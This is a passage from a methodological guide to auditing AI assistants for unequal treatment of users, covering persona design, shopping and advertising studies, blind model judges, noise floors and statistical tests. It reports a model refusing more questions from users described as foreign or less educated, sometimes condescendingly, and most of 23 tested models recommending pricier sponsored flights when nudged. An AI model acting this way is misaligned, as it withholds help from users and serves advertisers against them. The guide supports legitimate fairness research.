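The direction of the bias may also have changed since 2024. Tonneau and colleagues later found that GPT-5.2 suggested slightly higher salaries when it had classified a user as Black, but their study used different cues and questions. To track a gap over time, an auditor has to keep both the same.

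### Live shopping assistants

In 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues tested the live versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results. They asked 117 product questions from real chats, each three times, using logged-out sessions in the Netherlands. They did not test personas.

On average, two answers to the same question had 18% of their products in common for ChatGPT, 29% for Gemini and 42% for Google's AI Overviews. These figures are somewhat too low because product names were inconsistent, but they roughly show how much answers vary between repetitions. ChatGPT's answers differed from each other about as much as they differed from those of AI Overviews. An audit of ChatGPT that relied on overlap between product lists would therefore need many repetitions, and average price may be a steadier outcome.

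A first-person preference, such as "my pick", appeared in 79% of ChatGPT's answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% of Gemini's. An auditor can often treat that pick as ChatGPT's main recommendation, but needs another rule for Gemini, such as taking the first product listed.

Other tests compared AI shopping with older ways of finding products. Tangermann (2026), in *Google's AI Mode Is Ripping Shoppers Off With Vastly Higher Prices*, describes an experiment in which the e-commerce company Productrise found that the same products cost 21.6% more on average in Google's AI Mode than in ordinary Google search. The main seller differed nearly half the time, so AI Mode may have favoured more expensive shops without any shop changing its prices. Google responded that both services use the same product data and that shoppers can compare sellers. In an experiment described by ProMarket,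 Amit Zac and Michal Gal found that chatbots directed shoppers to established brands at higher prices, without a clear improvement in quality.

### Advertising in the answer and beside it

Google extended advertising to AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026. These adverts can depend on the user. OpenAI says it selects adverts based partly on the topic of the conversation, past chats, memory and the user's reactions to earlier adverts. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) notes that Google uses both the question and the generated answer to place adverts in AI Overviews, and that Microsoft uses signals from the conversation.

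SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* found adverts on 26% of about 50,000 commercial queries, but ChatGPT showed them only to users on its Free and Go plans, so an auditor using a more expensive plan would see none. Similarweb's *How ChatGPT Ads Are Reshaping Paid Search* found that 66% of adverts appeared after the second message or later, so an auditor who sent only one message per chat would miss most of them. Both companies sell marketing data, and their figures describe a product that is changing quickly.

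None of these studies of live shopping features and adverts compared matched personas, so they show that recommendations, sellers and adverts vary, but not whether a user's wealth, race or gender affects them. To test adverts, the auditor would put both personas on the same ad-supported plan with the same advertising settings, continue each chat for several turns, and record the adverts separately from the answer.

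Advertising can also affect which option an assistant recommends. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test of 23 models, in which the company deploying the assistant gently encouraged it to promote sponsored flights. Most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* then tested four instructions that users could add to their requests. The most effective one reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models.

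Asking for a table or a fixed format makes prices easy to collect, but it may also suppress the steering that the auditor wants to measure. Kantharuban and colleagues required structured answers and found the same trends when they removed the requirement, so the format does not always matter. An auditor can check whether it does by sending part of the sample in the words an ordinary user would choose and extracting the prices afterwards.

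## Comparing free-text answers

Prices are often only a small part of an answer. For example, the car buyer asks whether they have to pay $900 for a warranty they never agreed to. The assistant might tell Jake Becker, "You don't owe this. Write to the dealer and ask for a refund." It might tell Jabari Washington, "You may want to check your contract, and a lawyer could help you decide." Jabari's answer is more hesitant and less useful, and following it could cost him a lawyer's fee.

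The two answers differ in wording, tone and advice at once, so the auditor can't compare them by subtracting one number from another. The auditor can instead count features chosen in advance, measure how much the texts differ, ask a judge who doesn't know which persona received which answer to compare them, or have a language model search for recurring differences.

### Counting features chosen in advance

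The auditor writes a rule for each feature and applies it to every answer without looking at the persona. The auditor can then calculate the gap the same way as for prices.

| Feature | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Whether the assistant declined fully, partly or not at all | A search for phrases such as "I can't help" misses an answer that politely changes the subject. |
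| Correctness | Whether the conclusion matches an answer key | A long answer can reach the right conclusion and still contain a false claim. |
| Warnings | Whether a particular warning appears, such as one about dealers' margins on loans | A count of all warnings gives a standard disclaimer as much weight as a useful one. |
| Length | The number of words | Extra words may be detail or padding. |
| Reading level | The Flesch–Kincaid grade | Punctuation can change the grade more than vocabulary does. |

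The formula for the reading level is

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

Suppose the assistant gives Jake ten steps of eight words each, all ending in full stops. It gives Jabari the same steps as bullet points without full stops, and the software counts them as one sentence of 80 words. Jabari's answer then scores 28 reading grades higher, although the words are identical. An auditor should convert all answers to the same plain format before scoring them.

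Coded features are easy to interpret, but they reveal only what the auditor thought to look for.

### Facts that change with the user

Correctness has the clearest standard of these features. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara placed a short description of a user before multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 answered less accurately when the description suggested less education or weaker English. Claude 3 Opus declined more questions from users described as foreign and less educated, sometimes in condescending language. An auditor who scored only the answered questions would have missed both the extra refusals and their tone.

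Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used real conversations instead of descriptions. They took 8,011 chats by 1,396 people from PRISM, a public dataset that records each person's age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics. They placed every chat before every test question and had Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answer. The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, eligibility for US government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. Each required a yes, a no or a single number, and the right answer did not depend on who was asking.

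The researchers distinguish sensitivity from bias, which auditors often confuse. A model is *sensitive* to an attribute on a question if its answers differ significantly between groups. It is *biased* on a topic if the differences point the same way across all the questions. A model that advises Black users to see a doctor more often for headaches and less often for back pain could be sensitive on both questions without being biased overall.

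Llama 3 was sensitive to whether a user was Black or white on slightly under half of the 102 medical questions, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The answers also showed consistent biases. Both models tended to recommend a doctor more often to non-white users than to white users with the same symptoms, except for users of mixed ethnicity. Both were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits. Older users got lower salary suggestions and less encouragement to see a doctor. On political questions, women got more liberal answers than men. Hispanic users also got more liberal answers than white users, while Black users got more conservative ones.

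Qwen3 and Llama 3 had similar biases across groups on political facts (correlation 0.81) and medical advice (0.68). On legal questions, the correlation was −0.52, so Llama 3 often did not favour the groups that Qwen3 favoured. An audit of one assistant therefore cannot establish which groups another favours.

The effects were small. The largest average salary difference was just over $400. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers measured the probability that the model would answer "yes", so a question could count as sensitive even if most users got the same answer. The overall biases by gender and ethnicity were about 0.1 or less in log odds, which would move a 50% chance of a "yes" by two or three percentage points. Kearney and colleagues also selected the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain. A chat history is most likely to affect the answers to these questions,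 so the sensitivity scores probably overstate the effect on ordinary questions.

The conversations were not matched either. Many participants had been told to discuss their values or something controversial, and the models may have responded to the opinions they expressed. The researchers adjusted for the type of conversation, but not for its subject or the opinions in it. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so the results for race may partly reflect region. The results show that answers vary with users' real histories, but not which part of a history causes the variation.

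### Measuring tone with word lists

An assistant can give two users the same facts and still sound more confident with one of them. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 requests for career advice. A sentence before each request described the user as younger or older, male or female, and US-born or an immigrant, which made eight personas. Llama 3.1 70B and a January 2024 version of GPT-4 answered each request once per persona and refused none.

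Software then scored the answers for sentiment and counted words from fixed lists, including 18 markers of hedging such as "might" and "could". GPT-4 averaged 0.40 hedges for older US-born women and 0.77 for younger immigrant men. The researchers define these figures as rates per 100 words, but every hedging average they list is a rounded multiple of 1/30, as would be expected if they had divided simple counts by 30 answers. If the figures are counts per answer, GPT-4 used 12 hedges in its 30 answers to the first group and 23 in its 30 answers to the second, a difference of 11 words.

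A word list also counts words regardless of their meaning. "You could ask for a raise" offers an option, while "this could fail" expresses doubt, but a list that includes "could" counts both as hedging. An auditor can check a list by having people label a sample of the sentences it flags.

The two personas differ in age, gender and birthplace, so they are not a matched pair. Averaging over all eight personas helps separate the effects of these attributes. GPT-4's average was about 0.68 for younger users and 0.48 for older ones, compared with 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women. Any real difference seems to have more to do with age than with gender.

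### Measuring the distance between texts

An auditor who does not want to choose features can measure how much two texts differ overall. An embedding model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of how far apart two embeddings *a* and *b* are is the *cosine distance*:

distance = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

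It is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

The distance between Jabari's answer and Jake's means little by itself, because two answers to Jake are also some distance apart. The auditor therefore collects many answers for each persona and calculates

*D* = 2 × (average distance between Jabari's answers and Jake's) − (average distance among Jabari's answers) − (average distance among Jake's answers)

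If the average distance is 0.20 between the personas and 0.18 within each, *D* is 0.04. To see whether chance could produce this value, the auditor shuffles the persona labels among the answers thousands of times and recalculates *D* each time. If the assistant ignores the persona, the real value should be typical of the shuffled values. When the audit includes several requests, the auditor has to shuffle labels only among answers to the same request.

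The choice of distance affects what this test can detect. With cosine distance, *D* is the squared distance between the two groups' average embeddings, after scaling every embedding to the same length, so the test can miss a difference in how consistent the answers are. Suppose the assistant always tells Jabari that the warranty charge is doubtful, but tells Jake half the time that it is void and half the time that it is binding. The two averages might be almost the same, even though only Jake's advice varies.

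Two standard tests can detect this kind of difference. The *energy distance* uses the same formula as *D*, but with the straight-line distance between embeddings. The *maximum mean discrepancy* compares the groups using a similarity score, often one that falls quickly as the distance between two texts grows.

Embeddings are especially good at picking up differences in subject and type of text. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) mixed 18,900 prompts from a test of discrimination in decisions such as loan approvals with 18,900 real chat requests. A program that grouped the embeddings without source labels separated the two kinds with 99.7% accuracy. Such decision tests look very little like what users ask an assistant, which is also a reason not to rely on them in an audit.

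Embedding distance can miss small changes in wording that matter to the user. "You have to pay the $900" and "you don't have to pay the $900" share a subject and nearly all their words, so their embeddings may be close together. If an assistant greets users by name, the names can produce a measurable distance between answers that are otherwise the same, so auditors should remove them before computing embeddings.

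Even a clear result shows only that the answers differ, not which group got better advice or whether the difference matters. The auditor can look for an explanation by reading the answers furthest from the other group's average, but then needs one of the other methods to test that explanation.

### Asking a judge to compare answers blind

In a blind comparison, the auditor takes one answer from each side of a matched pair, removes the names and puts the answers in random order. A judge then answers a fixed question, such as "Which answer gives the user a better chance of getting the money back?", with a tie as a third option. The auditor reveals which answer belonged to which persona only after all the ratings are in. If the assistant treats the groups alike, each group's answers should win about equally often.

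The judge can be a person or a language model. A consumer lawyer would be the best judge of the warranty answers, but hiring one to assess thousands of them would be expensive. A language model is cheap enough to use on every pair, but its judgements may be biased towards the answer shown first or text in its own style, or may reflect the stereotypes that the audit is meant to detect.

Comparing answers side by side can reveal differences that separate ratings miss. Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate answers to 100,000 random chats from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and politeness. The ratings did not differ significantly by the gender or race that users' names suggested. But the average ratings were between 4 and 5, and two answers can both deserve a 5 for completeness even if one gives more detail.

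### Replaying real chats under different names

Eloundou and colleagues work at OpenAI, so they could apply blind comparison to requests that outside auditors cannot see. They took the first messages of about 1.1 million chats that ChatGPT Plus subscribers started in late 2023 and early January 2024, then had ChatGPT's models answer each message again as though the user had a different name.

The gender tests used 30 common American names, such as Ashley and Anthony. The race tests used 320 names associated with Asian, Black, Hispanic or white men and women. For each request, the researchers drew two names at random from each group, which gave four pairs of answers to compare. They tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, and used GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o also sorted the requests into nine domains, such as employment and travel, and 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter.

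One request in a public collection of chats was "suggest 5 simple projects for ece", where "ece" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects about 95% of the time when the user's name was Anthony, but divided its suggestions almost evenly between education and engineering when the name was Ashley.

Both the model judge and many human raters considered it a harmful stereotype to give a woman the education projects and a man the engineering projects. But such pairs can also arise by chance. If both names led to education projects half of the time, a quarter of the pairs would fit the stereotype and another quarter would reverse it. The researchers therefore subtract one rate from the other:

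score = P(the pair fits the stereotype) − P(the pair reverses it)

Let *p* be the share of Ashley's answers that are about education, and *q* the same share for Anthony. If every mixed pair counts as harmful, the score is

*p*(1 − *q*) − *q*(1 − *p*) = *p* − *q*

With *p* at about 50% and *q* at 5%, about 47.5% of pairs fit the stereotype and 2.5% reverse it. The score is the difference, 45%, which equals *p* − *q*. When answers fall into two obvious types, an auditor can therefore count them without a judge. A judge is useful for stories, jokes and letters, which have no such types to count.

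The longer version of the paper, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), adds that this gap disappeared when the request asked for "some" projects instead of "5". An auditor who tested only the "some" wording would have missed the stereotype, so testing several phrasings of each request is safer.

### How the judge was kept blind

At first, the researchers told the judge which group had received each answer, and it labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype. When they swapped the group labels on the same two answers, it often judged the new pairing harmful too, contradicting its first verdict.

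They solved this by not telling the judge who had received which answer. The judge saw the request and both answers, then chose one of three statements: that giving answer 1 to a woman and answer 2 to a man would be a harmful stereotype, that the reverse would be, or that neither would be. The judge therefore had to work out which answer fitted which stereotype.

The order of the answers also affected the judge, so the researchers ran every comparison in both orders. For each of the three possible conclusions, they kept the lower of the two probabilities the judge assigned, then rescaled the three results to add up to 100%. For example, if the judge gave a harmful stereotype a 90% probability in one order and 30% in the other, they would keep 30% as the value to rescale. A judge that favoured whichever answer came first would therefore produce few harmful ratings.

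The judge also overreported stereotypes when an answer addressed the user by name, so the researchers replaced names with a neutral placeholder. They removed refusals from the main comparison and checked them separately, because the model sometimes refused a request under one name and not the other by chance, and the judge often called this difference harmful. Harmful stereotypes were so rare that even a 1% refusal rate could have hidden them.

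The judge could still sometimes guess the groups from the answers. One user asked for a short biography of a book lover. The answer for Kimberly described "her passion for books", while the one for James used "he". On a scale from −1 (a clear reversal of a harmful stereotype) to 1 (a clear harmful stereotype), the judge rated this pair 0.94, while the average human rating was 0.10.

### What the replayed chats revealed

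For GPT-4o mini, the average rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 1% in every domain. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), the company's summary of the study, puts the rate at around 0.1% across all chats. Open-ended writing tasks, especially stories, had the highest rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo performed worst of the models, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task.

These rates are low but do not look like noise. For GPT-4o mini, pairs that reversed a stereotype were about a tenth as common as pairs that fitted one. If names had no effect, the two kinds would have been equally common.

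A low average can also hide a few large gaps. If one request in 450 had a gap as large as the one for "ece" and the others had none, the overall rate would be 0.1%. An auditor should therefore look at the requests with the highest scores as well as the average.

The rate was also about twice as high when the name was in ChatGPT's memory as when it was in the custom instructions, although the same tasks tended to score highest with both. ChatGPT surrounded custom instructions with a note to the model that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests, which may have weakened the effect. Outside auditors could imitate custom instructions through the API but not fully imitate memory, so they would probably have measured a smaller gap than users with stored names experienced.

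The researchers also compared four of the models with versions from before reinforcement learning, the late stage of training that rewards helpful answers. The finished models' rates were roughly a fifth as high. For example, one user had asked "What is 44:4". Before this training, GPT-4o mini's answer for Melissa was about a ratio of adults to infants, and its answer for Anthony was about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model's answer for both was that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

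All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates may not apply to ChatGPT in late 2026. OpenAI said in October 2024 that the method had become part of its standard evaluations.

The study's design has limits that testing newer models would not remove. The researchers replayed only the first message of each chat, and every message was in English. Like any audit that changes only a name, the study could not detect the effects of differences in how groups write or what they ask about. Kearney and colleagues' conversations include these differences, but are therefore not matched pairs.

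### Checking the judge against people

A model judge's ratings are useful only if they agree with those of the people whose judgement it replaces. Eloundou and colleagues recruited 454 online workers from English-speaking countries and gave them nearly the same instructions as the judge. Each test used about 50 pairs of answers to public requests. About 40 people rated each pair for stereotypes. For two questions about style, 50 people rated each pair.

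The table shows how closely the average human rating followed the judge's. Agreement in direction is the share of pairs on which both ratings leaned the same way. The last column shows the correlation when Llama 3.1 405B was the judge.

| What the judge rated | Correlation, GPT-4o | Agreement in direction, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 | 90% | 0.82 |
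| Asian–white stereotypes | 0.75 | 68% | 0.77 |
| Black–white stereotypes | 0.67 | 74% | 0.66 |
| Hispanic–white stereotypes | 0.34 | 42% | 0.69 |
| Simpler language | 0.48 | 58% | not reported |
| More technical terms | 0.67 | 76% | not reported |

GPT-4o was a good substitute for human raters on gender but a poor one on Hispanic stereotypes. The researchers conclude that judges from other companies did not agree substantially better with people. Most of their results support this, but on Hispanic stereotypes, Llama's ratings correlated twice as strongly with human ratings as GPT-4o's did. That test had only 43 pairs, so the difference is uncertain. Still, an auditor should compare several judges for each attribute and not assume that a judge that works for gender will also work for race.

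In one case where the judge and the human raters disagreed, a user had asked about RLHF, a method of training AI models with human feedback. The answer for Jun explained it correctly, while the one for Brady gave an invented medical term about intestinal gas. The judge gave this pair the highest possible score for an Asian stereotype, presumably because the Asian name got the technical answer. The average human rating was slightly below zero. The stereotype was usually easier to see when the judge and the human raters agreed. In a joke about Chinese oil demand, ChatGPT compared the demand to wanting a designer handbag when the user was Kimberly and a sports car when the user was Robert. The judge rated this pair 1.00 and people rated it 0.78.

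These correlations may be higher than an auditor would get from ordinary answers, because the researchers chose pairs from across the judge's whole range, including extreme cases that are rare in real chats. Most ordinary pairs would score close to zero, where small disagreements matter more.

The weaker agreement on race also makes it hard to compare race with gender. The judge found fewer harmful racial stereotypes than gender stereotypes in every domain except travel, but it may have missed some and wrongly flagged others. ChatGPT's slight tendency to match restaurants to the ethnicity of a name may explain the travel result. For example, it suggested an Asian fusion restaurant in San Francisco to Quynh and an upscale American one to Anne.

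An auditor can afford this kind of validation even when a fully human audit would be too expensive. The workers received $1.15 for reading the instructions and $0.50 for each of about 13,000 ratings. With platform fees, that comes to roughly $10,000 for about 300 pairs. Rating 100,000 pairs the same way would cost more than $3 million.

### Searching for differences nobody listed

The harmful-stereotype score measures only one kind of difference, which the researchers chose. To find differences they had not thought of, they used the model judge in a four-step search.

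1. **Brainstorm.** The judge reads seven requests at a time, each with one answer from each group. It knows the groups only as "Model A" and "Model B", and describes any difference that occurs more than once in at most six words.
2. **Consolidate.** The judge turns the descriptions into questions, such as "Which model uses simpler language?", and removes duplicates.
3. **Label.** The judge answers each question for every pair of answers, in both orders.
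4. **Select.** The researchers keep only differences that remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of questions.

The search for GPT-4o mini covered 100,000 random chats. Answers to women's names used more everyday language and gave simpler explanations than answers to men's names in 53% of pairs, and were more concise in 52%. Answers to men's names used more technical terms in 53% of pairs. Each figure would be 50% if there were no difference.

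Some differences depended on the task. In career advice, responses to women's names had a friendlier tone in 53.5% of pairs, while responses to men's names gave more advice on long-term planning in 51.7%. In stories, women's names led to more female main characters, which some users might welcome. Racial differences were smaller, and the run reported in the longer version of *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* found none between Black and white names across all chats.

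A figure of 53% can describe very different results, because the researchers count a tie as half a win for each side. The judge might have found the woman's answer simpler in 53% of pairs and the man's in 47%, or it might have found the woman's simpler in 6% and called the other 94% ties (6 + 94/2 = 53). The first result would be a slight tendency that few users could notice, while the second would be a consistent difference on a small set of requests. Auditors should therefore report wins, losses and ties separately.

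Another problem is that the judge agrees only weakly with people about which language is simpler. When a user asked for help with the sentence "I are to finish this", the judge rated one correction as simpler with complete confidence, but people tended to choose the other. Eloundou and colleagues describe these results as a proof of concept, and expect human ratings to be closer to 50%. The search is a good source of hypotheses, but an auditor still needs human raters or a coded feature to confirm that users would see a difference it finds.

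### Fishing for differences and confirming them

If an auditor compares two identical personas on 20 independent features at the usual 5% threshold, the probability that at least one feature looks significant by chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 100 features, it is over 99%. An auditor who reads the answers and then tests only the most striking feature has the same problem, because choosing that feature involved comparing it with many others.

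Amiri-Margavi and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of eight personas on four measures of tone for two models, a total of 224 comparisons. At a 5% threshold, chance alone could make about 11 of them significant. The published tables list the eight largest gaps in sentiment and hedging, and three of these pass that threshold without correction for multiple comparisons.

A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 224 comparisons, a result would need a *p*-value below about 0.0002, but the smallest in the published tables is 0.012. The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory and call for replication. Their results justify testing whether GPT-4 hedges more with younger users, but they do not establish that it does.

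An auditor can also hold out data, so that differences found in one set of answers are tested on another. Suppose the warranty request is one of 40 consumer disputes in an audit. The auditor sets aside the answers to 20 disputes unread and searches the rest for differences. There, the assistant appears to advise Black personas more often than white personas to consult a lawyer. The auditor writes down the exact rule for coding this advice and the expected direction of the gap, then applies the rule once to the unread answers.

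The auditor should hold out whole disputes, not individual answers. Otherwise, answers about the same warranty could fall in both halves, and a quirk of that request could be mistaken for a confirmed pattern. If each half also uses different names, the auditor can check whether the pattern extends beyond Jabari and Jake.

Even a real gap will usually be smaller in the held-out half, because the auditor chose the feature for its large gap, and chance probably helped make it large. If consulting a lawyer came up in 40% of answers to Black personas and 20% of answers to white personas during the search, but in 31% and 24% in the held-out half, the auditor should report a gap of 7 percentage points, not 20.

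## Testing whether a difference is real and what causes it

A gap that reappears in held-out answers can still have a cause other than the persona. The provider might have assigned most of Jabari's accounts to the same product experiment, or updated the model after the auditor collected Jake's answers. The auditor needs to know what else makes answers differ, and by how much.

### Sources of variation

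| Source | How it changes answers | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The model draws different words each time | Repeat each request from each persona |
| Wording | "Cheapest flight" and "lowest fare" may lead to different lists | Use many phrasings, the same ones for both personas |
| Persona details | One name or filler chat can have an effect of its own | Use several names and sets of fillers on each side |
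| Account | Accounts may have different versions of the product | Open several accounts per persona and assign them at random |
| Day | Fares, stock and search results change | Send both requests at the same time, on several days |
| Model version | An update can shift every answer | Test both personas on each version |
| Judge | The same answer can get a different rating the second time | Have a sample rated twice and compare the ratings |

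Repeating a request from the same account reduces only the first kind of variation. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, divides the variation in brand recommendations in a similar way and suggests using a pilot to decide how many repeats to run. The calculation uses reliability, which is the share of the variation in average results that reflects real differences between questions:

reliability = *V*₁ / (*V*₁ + *V*₂ / *n*)

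Here *V*₁ is the variance between questions, *V*₂ is the variance between repeats of one question, and *n* is the number of repeats. A reliability of 0.8 requires *n* = 4*V*₂ / *V*₁. For 250 distinct questions, one or two repeats were enough. For five versions of one gift question, five repeats gave a reliability of only 0.27, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.52. Matched personas resemble versions of one question, so an auditor will probably need many repeats. Żatuchin has ties to a company that sells a product using this method and withdrew several earlier results because they came from synthetic data.

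### The noise floor

The *noise floor* is how much an assistant's answers differ when the persona stays the same, and auditors can measure it with twin controls. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Instability Floors* for AI agents that make decisions about invented patients. They ran 16 cases ten times each on a model identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, keeping each patient's description the same. On average, two runs of the same case disagreed on 8.7% of decisions. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no criteria. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, so auditors have to measure the floor for each assistant and each outcome.

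In an earlier pilot, six of 24 decisions changed when the researchers described the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. Five of 24 decisions also changed when the description stayed the same. Without this second measurement, the six changes might have looked like discrimination.

For yes-or-no outcomes, Bellibatlu and colleagues derive an exact relationship between the floor and the disagreement between two personas. If the probability of a "yes" is *p* for one persona and *q* for the other,

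disagreement between personas = ½ [2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*q*(1 − *q*)] + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term is the average noise floor of the two personas. In the earlier example, where signs of wealth raised the chance of an expensive flight from 40% to 50%, the gap adds only 0.1², or 1 percentage point, to an average floor of 49%, so a disagreement rate close to the floor is not evidence of equal treatment. The auditor also has to check the direction of the differences, because a real gap produces more differences in one direction than the other.

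Setting the temperature to zero does not reliably remove the noise. It did for three of four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but a model on a company's servers still gave inconsistent answers 2.3% of the time. A zero-temperature test can also misrepresent a product that samples its answers. If a cue moves the chance of a "yes" from 49% to 51%, users will hardly notice, but at zero temperature the answer changes from "no" to "yes" every time.

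For prices, the noise floor is the spread of the differences between twins. An auditor can also run the whole analysis on two sets of answers from the same persona. Any gap it finds must be a false alarm. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar null test, which compares two samples from one model.

### Testing paired differences

To test for a gap, the auditor subtracts Jake's result from Jabari's for the same request at the same time. This removes the effect of anything that affected both, such as a holiday weekend when every fare was high. The subtraction must always go in the same direction. Morosini and colleagues, for example, made some personas older and others younger, so averaging "after minus before" across them could cancel out a real effect of age.

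A *sign-flip permutation test* then checks whether chance could explain the average difference. If the assistant ignores the name, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The auditor flips the signs in every possible combination and recalculates the average each time:

*p*-value = combinations with an average at least as far from zero as the real one / all combinations

Six requests give 2⁶, or 64, combinations. Even if Jabari gets the higher fare all six times, the *p*-value cannot be lower than 2/64, or about 0.031, because the test counts both the real combination and its reverse, in which he gets the lower fare every time.

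This limit matters when an audit makes several comparisons. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, had models rate patients' pain and choose treatments, changing only the patient's race and sex. They compared seven groups with white men. With seven comparisons, the smallest *p*-value would have to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, to count as significant. A test on the six cases in their first study could not have reached that threshold, because it would have needed at least nine cases. Their second study added 50 cases written by a clinician.

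With 50 cases, there are too many combinations to try, so a computer draws a random sample. Young and Matthews first drew 10,000 combinations, but one corrected *p*-value moved from 0.064 to 0.044 between two analyses of the same data, so they switched to 200,000.

### Repeated answers to the same request

Ten answers to one request are not ten independent pieces of evidence, because a quirk of that request affects them all. The *design effect* measures how much this reduces the information in a sample:

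design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here *m* is the number of answers per request and *r* is the correlation between them. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people AI models mention by name, *m* was 20 and *r* was 0.258. This gave a design effect of 5.90, so 2,400 answers were equivalent to only 407 independent ones. Even a weak correlation matters when there are many repeats. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages sway AI judges, the correlation was 0.066, but there were about 133 observations per item, so 8,387 observations were equivalent to about 870 independent ones.

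Ignoring this makes results look too certain. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A simple remedy is to average the differences for each request, then run the sign-flip test on those averages. The same problem arises when one account sends many requests, so the auditor may need to average by account too.

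### How many runs an audit needs

Suppose fares have a standard deviation *σ* of $150, and the auditor wants to detect a gap *Δ* of $20. The usual aim is 80% power at the 5% significance level, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the gap really is $20. The corresponding normal distribution values are 0.84 and 1.96, which add up to 2.8.

If the two groups are not paired, the number of runs in each group is

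*n* = 2 × 2.8² × *σ*² / *Δ*² = 2 × 7.84 × 150² / 20² = 882

If the answers are paired and the two fares in a pair have a correlation *ρ* of 0.6, much of the variation cancels out. The number of pairs is

*n* = 2 × 2.8² × *σ*² × (1 − *ρ*) / *Δ*² = 882 × 0.4 ≈ 353

Pairing therefore reduces the total from 1,764 answers to 706. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns about a common shortcut, using one group's variance where the formula needs the variance of the difference. In this example, the shortcut would give 176 pairs, half the number needed.

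The figure of 353 assumes that every pair is independent. If the auditor instead sends each request ten times from each persona, and the ten differences have a correlation of 0.3, the number of pair runs is

*n* = 353 × [1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3] = 353 × 3.7 ≈ 1,307

That takes 131 requests with ten repeats each. Sending 353 different requests once each would give the same precision with about a quarter of the runs. More repeats reduce the number of requests needed, but never below about 106 (353 × 0.3).

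The flight audit described earlier has 360 accounts, which form 180 pairs for the race test. The auditor runs each pair on two travel dates, which gives 360 pair runs. If a pair's differences on the two dates have a correlation of 0.3, detecting a $20 gap would take 459 pair runs, so the planned audit could detect only gaps of about $23 or more. Its result would also apply only to one route on two dates, however many accounts the auditor opened.

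An auditor can estimate the spread and correlations from a pilot. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates power and allows for repeated answers.

### Many comparisons and claims of no difference

The Bonferroni correction can miss real gaps when an audit makes many comparisons. *Holm's method* gives the same protection against false alarms but misses fewer gaps. It compares the smallest of *m* *p*-values with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on until a *p*-value exceeds its threshold. The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* allows some false alarms but limits the expected share of findings that are false. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank *i* at which the *p*-value is at most 0.05 × *i*/*m*, and keeps every result up to that rank.

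Whether a difference counts as significant depends on which comparisons the auditor corrects together. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons across 24 configurations of 17 models. When they applied Holm's method to each set of seven comparisons, six differences remained significant, all of them higher pain ratings or more frequent offers of opioids for Black patients. When they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg method to all 1,386 comparisons, none remained significant. The first approach suits a claim about one model and the second a claim about the whole study, so the auditor should choose between them before seeing the results.

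An audit that is too small can miss a real gap, so a non-significant result does not show equal treatment. To claim that there is no meaningful gap, the auditor needs an *equivalence test*. The auditor first sets a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter, and then runs two one-sided tests. These rule out a larger gap in either direction if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin.

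With a margin of $20, an interval from −$6 to $14 supports a claim of equivalence. An interval from −$12 to $24 includes both zero and gaps beyond the margin, so that audit would be inconclusive. For an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true gap is zero, the number of independent pairs is

*n* = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² × *σ*² × (1 − *ρ*) / margin² ≈ 385

Young and Matthews ruled out any difference in pain ratings of more than one point on a scale from 0 to 10, a margin they acknowledge is generous. On the 50 clinician-written cases, they also ruled out a difference of more than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons. The evidence was weaker on how often models offered an opioid. In nine of 238 comparisons, they could not rule out a gap of more than 10 percentage points.

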